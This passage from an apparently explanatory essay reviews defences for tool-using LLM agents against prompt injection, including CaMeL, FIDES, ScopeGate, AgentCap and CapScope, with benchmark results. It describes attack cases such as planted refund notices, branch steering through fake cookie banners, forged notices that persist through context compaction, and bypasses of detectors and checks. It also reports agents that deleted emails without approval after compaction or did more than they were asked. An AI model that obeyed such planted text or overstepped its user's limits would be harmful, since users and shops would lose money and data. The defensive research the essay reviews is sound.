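Sometimes the planning model needs to know something about the contents. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user wants the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one contains a meeting request. The planning model has a quarantined model check for such a request and return "true" or "false". If the answer is "true", a second query extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A policy can let the agent act on the true-or-false answer because one bit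 can't contain an injected instruction.

Limiting an answer to one bit stops an email from diverting the assistant to a different task. But if the question is whether to pay a refund, a wrong answer still costs the shop money.

### Security and lost tasks on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The task figures below are from runs without attacks. The last column excludes attacks that the researchers think the benchmark wrongly counted as successful.

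| Agent | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The zeros are more informative than the low rates that detectors and retrained models achieved on the same benchmark, because the policy check reads only labels and rewording an attack can't get it past, although the attacks tested were fixed texts here too. But task performance fell sharply, with the simple average of the four task scores dropping from 84% for the undefended agent to 50% for FIDES with its checks on.

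Some of the failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making needless calls, which better models should do less often. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Other failures occurred because the policy correctly blocked an action the task required, such as paying a bill according to instructions in a file, and a better model doesn't help with those.

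Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. An independent test supports the claim about security but shows a similar loss of useful work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. With its policy checks off, CaMeL completed 66.7% of tasks with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with either model.

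Across both models, five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs without policy checks, and none succeeded in 588 runs with them. Most of the protection therefore came from writing the plan first. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the user's task gave the plan no reason to call the tool the attacker needed. A plan to summarize recent payments, for example, contains no payment call. But an attacker who knows the design will target the other 47 pairings, where the plan already contains a suitable call. The benchmark's fixed attacks are weak evidence of how often that would work, so these results don't settle whether the policy checks are worth losing half the tasks.

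*AutoDojo* (2026) partly tests this by generating new attacks. It ran CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with five models. Attack success rates against these two defences were mostly below 3%, whether the attacks were fixed or generated. Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50.4% of the fixed attacks and 34.7% of the generated ones succeeded.

These designs also add development work and model calls. CaMeL's privileged model writes code to process results it hasn't seen, so it must be given their format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add the format of every tool's output to the tool descriptions in both of its benchmarks. It describes this as a modest, one-time task for developers. FIDES adds a round trip to a model for every query about hidden data.

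### Plans for a screen the planner can't see

AgentDojo's tools return structured data, which makes planning ahead fairly easy. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally chooses each click after seeing the result of the last one. In the paper's design, the privileged model must write a complete plan without seeing the screen, including what to do if a cookie banner appears or a click fails. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in AgentDojo.

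The resulting agent planned blind but kept up to 57% of the performance of the best ordinary agents. Smaller open models did up to 19% better with the design than without it.

The researchers also found an attack that a fixed plan doesn't stop, which they call branch steering. The plan includes a step for closing cookie banners, because many websites have them. The attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner. The quarantined model reports a banner at the advertisement's coordinates, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. Every action was in the plan, and the attacker only supplied false information about which branch to take. CaMeL's policies can't easily help, because "send an email to this address" has a meaning that a policy can check, while "click at this point" does not. Foerster and colleagues tried two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's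 code and using a second model to confirm the first model's output, and built attacks to get past each one.

### Tasks that consist of following the text

Branch steering and the false complaint both exploit the fact that CaMeL and FIDES can't verify whether outside text is true. The two systems can still guarantee that the text doesn't add steps to a task or supply a value that a policy reserves for trusted sources.

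Some tasks require the agent to do what a text says. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attack replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent must trust the file to complete the task, so it pays the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude this case from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. Garby and colleagues found that four independently built systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, left much the same few cases unsolved. They conclude, reasonably, that this is a limit of tracking information and not a fault in one design.

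How much this matters depends on the task. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of steps depends on the data the agent reads. The steps depended on that data in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks.

A clever planning model can make an agent less secure. When asked to follow a file's instructions precisely, with policy checks off, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and ran the tool that instruction called for. The privileged model never saw the file, as the design requires, but its program gave the file's author access to every tool.

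### Deciding what to trust

Someone has to decide which data to label as untrusted. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a real company has no list of the places where attackers will put their text. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might relabel a document as "trusted" after a detector finds no injection in it, but they warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee. If an injection got past the detector, the policy check would treat the attacker's text as trusted.

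Garby and colleagues make this decision part of the plan, which is the code their agent, Randori, writes before it reads anything from outside. Randori can mark particular data as trusted, which they call endorsement, only in this code. It completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice what CaMeL scored with policy checks on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both used the file that specifies whom to pay, and they worked because the plan had endorsed that file. When the researchers forbade endorsement, the attack failed, and the scores for the two models they retested fell by 10 to 13 percentage points. Randori therefore recovers most of the lost tasks by taking a limited and visible risk on the tasks that need it.

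For plans without endorsement, Garby and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of noninterference, which means roughly that changing the untrusted inputs can't change anything the system treats as trusted. FIDES provides a weaker guarantee. It tracks data that the agent copies from place to place, but an observer may still learn something secret from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because full noninterference would have blocked too many tasks.

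CaMeL had no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found errors in its tracking. One involves a variable that the program leaves unchanged:

```
rich = True
check = True
if balance > threshold: check = False
if check: rich = False
if rich: send_email(...)
```

If the balance is high, the interpreter marks "check" as secret and skips the line that would change "rich". It therefore never marks "rich" as secret, and the email that goes out reveals that the balance is above the threshold. A privileged model that has read only an honest user's request is unlikely to write code like this. A more worrying error in practice is that when a plan inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL treated the result as trusted. Ordinary plans often fill in templates this way.

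### Writing the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues say an important limitation of CaMeL is that someone has to write and maintain its policies. If the policies are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they learn to agree to everything. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence he had seen, but he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. He admits that he still hasn't fully worked out AWS's permission system.

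A developer can write the rules once for the shop's assistant, which does the same few jobs every day, but a personal assistant keeps getting new kinds of request. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system that tries to produce the rules automatically for each task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and report the result in a named GitHub repository, but hidden text in one of the PDFs names the attacker's repository instead. IntentCap lets the PDFs fill in the table cells and the body of the report, but only the user's request can determine the repository. A language model proposes a short-lived permission for the task, and ordinary software rejects it if it goes beyond what the user authorised, even if an attacker has fooled the model.

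Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, and IntentCap wrongly accepted none of them. When they merged all the sources into one trusted category, the software accepted 94% of the events it should have refused, so its correct refusals clearly depend on distinguishing between sources. The results are preliminary because the researchers haven't yet measured complete attacks on a running agent or let attackers adapt to the system.

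Rules about sources also don't cover what has already happened in a session. *CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL's policies check one call at a time and can't express a requirement about a whole run. In the shop, a policy that checks only whether each refund goes to the right card could approve the same refund twice. *CaMeLoT* adds rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Software can check the plan against these rules before any of it runs.

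## Authorising each action outside the model

CaMeL and FIDES check each tool call, but to use them developers have to rebuild the agent around software that tracks where every value came from. Developers can instead leave the agent as it is and put a check in front of its tools. Many agents have no such check because their developers did no more than choose which tools to supply.

### The right tool and the wrong account

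The shop's assistant can read emails, look up orders and issue refunds. It has no tool for deleting customers, so no email can make it delete one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls this choice of tools "capability gating", where "capability" means an ability the agent has, not Hardy's unforgeable reference. Per-call authorisation is a separate control that decides whether a particular call may run with the values it contains.

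Suppose the planted refund notice fools the model, which produces this call:

```
issue_refund(order = 5512, amount = 48.00, account = "GB-7730-1184")
```

The call passes the first control because the refund tool is on the assistant's list, the amount is a number and the account has the right format. But the account belongs to the stranger, and without a further check, anyone who can influence the model can choose where the refund goes. Software that looked up order 5512 and compared the account with the card used to pay for it would refuse the call.

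### An audit of three toolkits

Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, examined the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. By default, none of the three used ordinary software to check the values in each call before running it.

LangChain finds the tool by its name, usually checks the form of the input, and runs it. Developers can attach callbacks, which are functions that run when something happens, but a callback's return value can't stop the call. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the permitted actions and the scope of the access key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. (Stripe's own servers may check more, which the audit didn't cover.)

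These findings are about defaults. Developers can add a check or a human approval step to LangChain, and the audit doesn't show how many have. Mellafe Zuvic claims only that the products leave this job to the developer, not that he found a vulnerability in any of them. He also ran a scripted call through LangChain to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the simulated payment system applied the change.

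The gap matters only if models make such calls. In his tests on 27 models, planted text presented the attacker's action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action at an average rate of 60.3%, and the 15 flagship models at 18.9%. Individual rates ranged from GPT-4o mini, which tried every time, to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never did. These rates count attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts. His inference that companies use cheaper models for high-volume work such as answering customers is plausible, but he has no data on which models they run.

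### ScopeGate's five checks

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed control, ScopeGate, receives each proposed call and applies five rules without using a model:

1. The tool must be on the policy's list.
2. Each restricted value, such as a payout account, must be on its approved list.
3. An amount of money must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. A call that could cause harm if repeated must come with an identifying key from trusted software.
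5. ScopeGate refuses anything that has not passed the other checks, including any call that causes an error.

An early version had a bug in the third rule, which refused a payment if the amount was greater than the ceiling. Computers have a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for which every such comparison is false, so the rule never refused a payment of NaN pounds. A deterministic control can be wrong, but once someone corrects this bug, the same trick no longer works.

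None of 48 handwritten attempts to bypass the corrected version worked. In an adaptive test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and saw the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. These results come from one author's preprint, which used his own tests and mocked payments, and 40 rounds is few compared with the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed. The design is better evidence than the test results, because ScopeGate never reads the email and so persuasive wording can't affect it. An attacker has to find a mistake in its code or its policy.

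ScopeGate's fixed lists suit a merchant that always receives money in the same account. The shop pays a different card each time and needs a rule that compares values:

```
allow issue_refund(order, amount, account) only if:
    order.customer = verified sender of this email
    account = card that paid for the order
    0 < amount ≤ 50
    amount + earlier refunds on the order ≤ order total
    refunds paid today < 20
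```

The second condition stops the planted notice, and the fourth prevents the assistant from refunding an order twice. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the software to run this check on every refund, whichever agent or program requests it.

### A capability for one payment

Hardy's remedy for a confused deputy was to make each request carry its own authority. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, adapt this to agents:

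1. The model proposes a call and states its purpose, chosen from a fixed list.
2. A policy engine checks the call against the developer's rules.
3. If the call passes, the engine issues a signed token for that agent, session, action and resource.
4. A gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the tool.

In the banking example, the token for sending money expires after 30 seconds and covers one payment. An attacker who steals the token can therefore do very little with it, whereas an ordinary agent may hold a credential that works all day.

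Hardy's design required the user to hand over a capability for the file they named, whereas in AgentCap the stranger who emails the shop hands over only an account number. The policy engine then issues the token for whatever call the model proposes, so it would authorise the confused request if it checked nothing else. The model also supplies the stated purpose, so "refund for damaged goods" doesn't show that the refund is legitimate. AgentCap relies instead on a rule that refuses a payee that appears only in untrusted text, so the shop's payee would have to come from the order record.

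On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o. Without attacks, task completion fell by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 with GPT-4o. These losses are much smaller than CaMeL's, probably because AgentCap still lets the model read outside text and choose its next step from it. The attacks were fixed, and each result comes from a single run. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only needed the agent to write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a value the policy did not protect or a source it did not label.

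### Passing authority between agents

Large tasks often involve several agents, and when one hands work to another, the second may act with more authority than the user granted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the bank's software accepts it as a legitimate caller and makes the payment.

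Existing login standards only partly prevent this. OAuth lets a user give an application limited access without sharing a password, and an extension can record a chain of parties acting for one another. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), the chain doesn't by itself reduce the permissions at each step. A token that permits reading documents and sending email can't also forbid the agent from emailing those documents to an outsider.

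In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) present CapScope, a system that gives each agent in a team of programming agents its own permissions. A "runner" runs the tests and a "patcher" edits the code. Suppose an attacker plants a notice in the test output that a signing key has changed and must be replaced in the code. A policy shared by the whole team has to allow code edits, because the team needs them to repair the code. Under CapScope, the runner reads the notice but can't replace the key, because only the patcher can edit code, and the patcher hasn't read the notice.

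The team ran 75 attacked repairs under each of several policies. The planted action succeeded 47 times with no restrictions, 33 times with a shared policy written for the task, and 3 times with CapScope. Agents using CapScope completed 68 repairs, as many as with the shared policy and four fewer than with no restrictions, but they took more than twice as long on average as unrestricted agents. The tests covered five small programs and one model, so the effects on speed and completed repairs could be quite different in a large project.

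Authority also has to end when the task does. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a grant that specifies its purpose, the data it may handle, what it may do with the data and where it may send them. An agent can pass on part of its grant but can't add to it. If the user cancels the task, the system revokes the first grant and every grant derived from it. In five tests, a worker agent tried to send its results after a cancellation. A plain list of approved destinations allowed all five attempts, while DelegateGuard refused them all.

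*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a custodian program that, like the proxy the NCSC suggests, keeps credentials away from the agent. The custodian also checks the grant and performs the operation itself.

### When a summary replaces the user's words

A long task can produce more text than a model can process at once. The software then has a model summarise the earlier conversation and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. The summary may omit what the user forbade.

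In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent cleaned up an inbox under an instruction not to delete emails without approval. It followed the instruction in all 100 sessions before compaction replaced its context with a summary, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the restriction. Repeating the restriction after compaction reduced the 30 sessions to 13. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compaction preserved only 17% of users' restrictions on average in one set of tests. Long-term memory has a similar fault. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, the stored memory kept a claim but lost the limits on how the agent could use it.

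The shop's refund rule is safe from this because it is part of the payment software and never passes through a summary. But some systems work out the rules from the user's latest message. Progent, for example, uses a language model to turn the request into a list of permitted calls, which ordinary software then enforces. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. The software inserted the summary as if it were a message from the user every time.

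Fei and colleagues tested this with a rent payment. The user gives the landlord's account number and asks the agent to read a notice, written by an attacker, that lists a different account. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Progent's rules allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases when it derived them from the summary, and in none when it derived them from the user's own words.

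A better summary can't fully solve the problem. Let p_L be the probability that a system allows a payment to an account taken from a genuine notice, and p_A the probability for a forged one. Fei and colleagues prove that if the system sees only text, with no record of who wrote it, then

```
p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)
```

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. If the forgery reads exactly like a genuine notice, TV is zero, and the system accepts both equally often.

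Their remedy stores the user's messages unchanged, each with a cryptographic tag, and derives the rules only from those messages. The agent still works from the summary. If a message is missing or altered, the system permits nothing. In 40 attacked sessions, no attack succeeded with this remedy, compared with 7 without it. It can't protect a user who asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, because the user's request then lets the contents of the notice determine the account. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex, whose reviewer now treats summaries as the assistant's words.

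### Rules written by a model

Writing rules for every tool is tedious, and developers may be tempted to have a model do it. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that had one attempt to translate written policies into Rego, a language for access rules. For policies meant to forbid something, 62.5% of the results were wrong. Some rules meant for "the assigned nurse" gave access to every nurse. The code was valid, so a syntax check would not have caught the mistake.

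Mellafe Zuvic would not let any part of a policy come from a model's output, even if the model wrote it long before the agent ran. CapScope has a model draft the policy, but only before any file's contents are read, so the attacker's text can't influence the draft. The draft can still be wrong without an attack, and two repairs failed because it left out a permission the patcher needed. A complete ban on model-written policy seems stricter than the shop needs, since a person can read five lines and test them against old refunds, but a company with thousands of rules can't rely on that kind of review.

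Granting even slightly too much access can undo the protection. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the initial grants, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though DelegateGuard enforced the rules correctly.

### Actions that the rules allow

A false complaint about a broken lamp can still meet every condition in the shop's rule, because none of them checks whether the lamp is broken.

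DelegateGuard has the same difficulty with data. One of its test agents reviews code and posts its comments publicly, so an attacker who gets the agent to include a secret in a comment needs no further permission. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any check that ignores content must allow a comment containing a secret if it allows a harmless one, because it cannot distinguish the two requests. With DelegateGuard, 9 of 45 attacked workflows still leaked data, all through code review. A filter that searched the outgoing text stopped every leak in a related test but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

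Several permitted steps can also add up to something the user forbade. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an outside auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. A planted note gets the agent to copy the full invoices into report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, and only the file's history shows the problem.

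Software professionals interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that, even without an attacker, did more than they were asked to while staying within their permissions.

### What a person can catch

A person who knows what the user wanted might notice such cases. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each approved or refused 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens:

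| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool and values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Values, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

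With the usual prompt, a short description, reviewers approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They approved fewer when given more information, although it is uncertain whether the final screen improved on the full log, because the statistical interval for the difference includes no effect. Even with the best screen, they approved about a quarter. Reviewers in real use may well do worse, because almost all the requests they see are legitimate, which gives them less reason to look closely.

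They also get tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the users had switched to automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Some programming agents let users approve a kind of action for the rest of the session. If a clerk did that for refunds, the shop would again control only which tools the assistant has.

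The software also has to act on the person's decision, but it doesn't always do so. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested public workflows for n8n, a program for automating office tasks. In 4 of the 59 workflows, the action went ahead after the reviewer clicked "Reject". One of them followed its rejection branch and then recorded the request as approved. In the CrewAI toolkit, half of the approved actions never happened after the program paused and resumed. In the Agno toolkit, a reviewer approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment used up the reserve first, but the transfer still ran in all four tests. A payment program therefore needs to check the conditions again when it pays.

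Human approval is most useful to the shop for the few refunds that a rule can't settle. At 33 seconds each, a clerk could review 20 in about 11 minutes, but would probably stop reading them if there were 500 a day.

### Monitoring after the call

Monitoring that only observes can't stop the first refund. The LangChain callbacks have this weakness, and Bouras and colleagues require a hook that can block a call before it runs.

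AgentCap combines monitoring with automatic containment. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score whenever the software refuses a call or detects something abnormal. After three such events, the score is below 0.3 and the agent loses all its permissions. In 23 variations of these settings, containment took between one and ten abnormal events.

This would stop a model that keeps proposing forbidden refunds. It wouldn't stop an ordinary refund prompted by a false complaint, since nothing about the call is abnormal. Because refused calls lower the score, a vandal might also shut down the shop's assistant for everyone by sending a few emails that provoke such calls.

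A detector is more useful before a call than after it, because the software can still block the call. Only recording an alert would not have stopped the auditor from receiving the invoices. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces which files went into which others, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the software used the monitor to block calls, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

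### A limit on the loss

The shop can at least limit what false complaints cost. Its rule allows at most £50 per refund and 20 refunds a day:

```
maximum daily loss = £50 × 20 = £1,000
```

This holds whatever anyone tells the model, even if every refund that day is fraudulent. It doesn't depend on an attack success rate, so a new kind of attack can't make it out of date.

The limit does depend on the payment software, which must keep the count itself and give the assistant no way to reset it. The software must reserve a place in the count before it pays, or two simultaneous calls could both take the twentieth place. Every agent and program that can issue refunds through the assistant's account must share the count. Because the limit resets each day, an attacker could take £2,000 within minutes by striking on both sides of midnight, or £7,000 over a week if nobody noticed.

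The limit also means that on a busy day the twenty-first honest customer has to wait for a clerk, and an attacker can cause the same delay by using up the allowed refunds. The shop should therefore set the numbers somewhat above its normal refund levels.

Some risk remains after all these safeguards. Suppose that 200 dishonest emails arrive each day and each has a 0.5% chance of getting a £50 refund. The expected loss is £50 a day, which may be less than the clerk's time would cost. But the 0.5% is a guess that may change as attackers learn, while the £1,000 doesn't depend on that guess. A cautious owner would use the expected loss to decide whether the assistant is worthwhile and the £1,000 to decide whether the shop could survive a bad week.

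A refund limit does not protect customers' addresses. An assistant that can read all of them and write to outsiders might reveal the whole list in one message. The shop can let the assistant read only the order of the customer who wrote, so that one email exposes at most one order. An organisation that can't find such a restriction, and couldn't accept the worst case, fails David C's test and should not give the task to an agent. An organisation should also decline to use an agent if the necessary checks would leave it with nothing useful to do.

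Declining may only mean removing a tool. A hospital that can't accept a single wrong prescription could still let an assistant draft changes for a doctor but not submit them. The doctor then has to check each draft against the patient's record, because signing drafts unread would in effect let the assistant change prescriptions itself.
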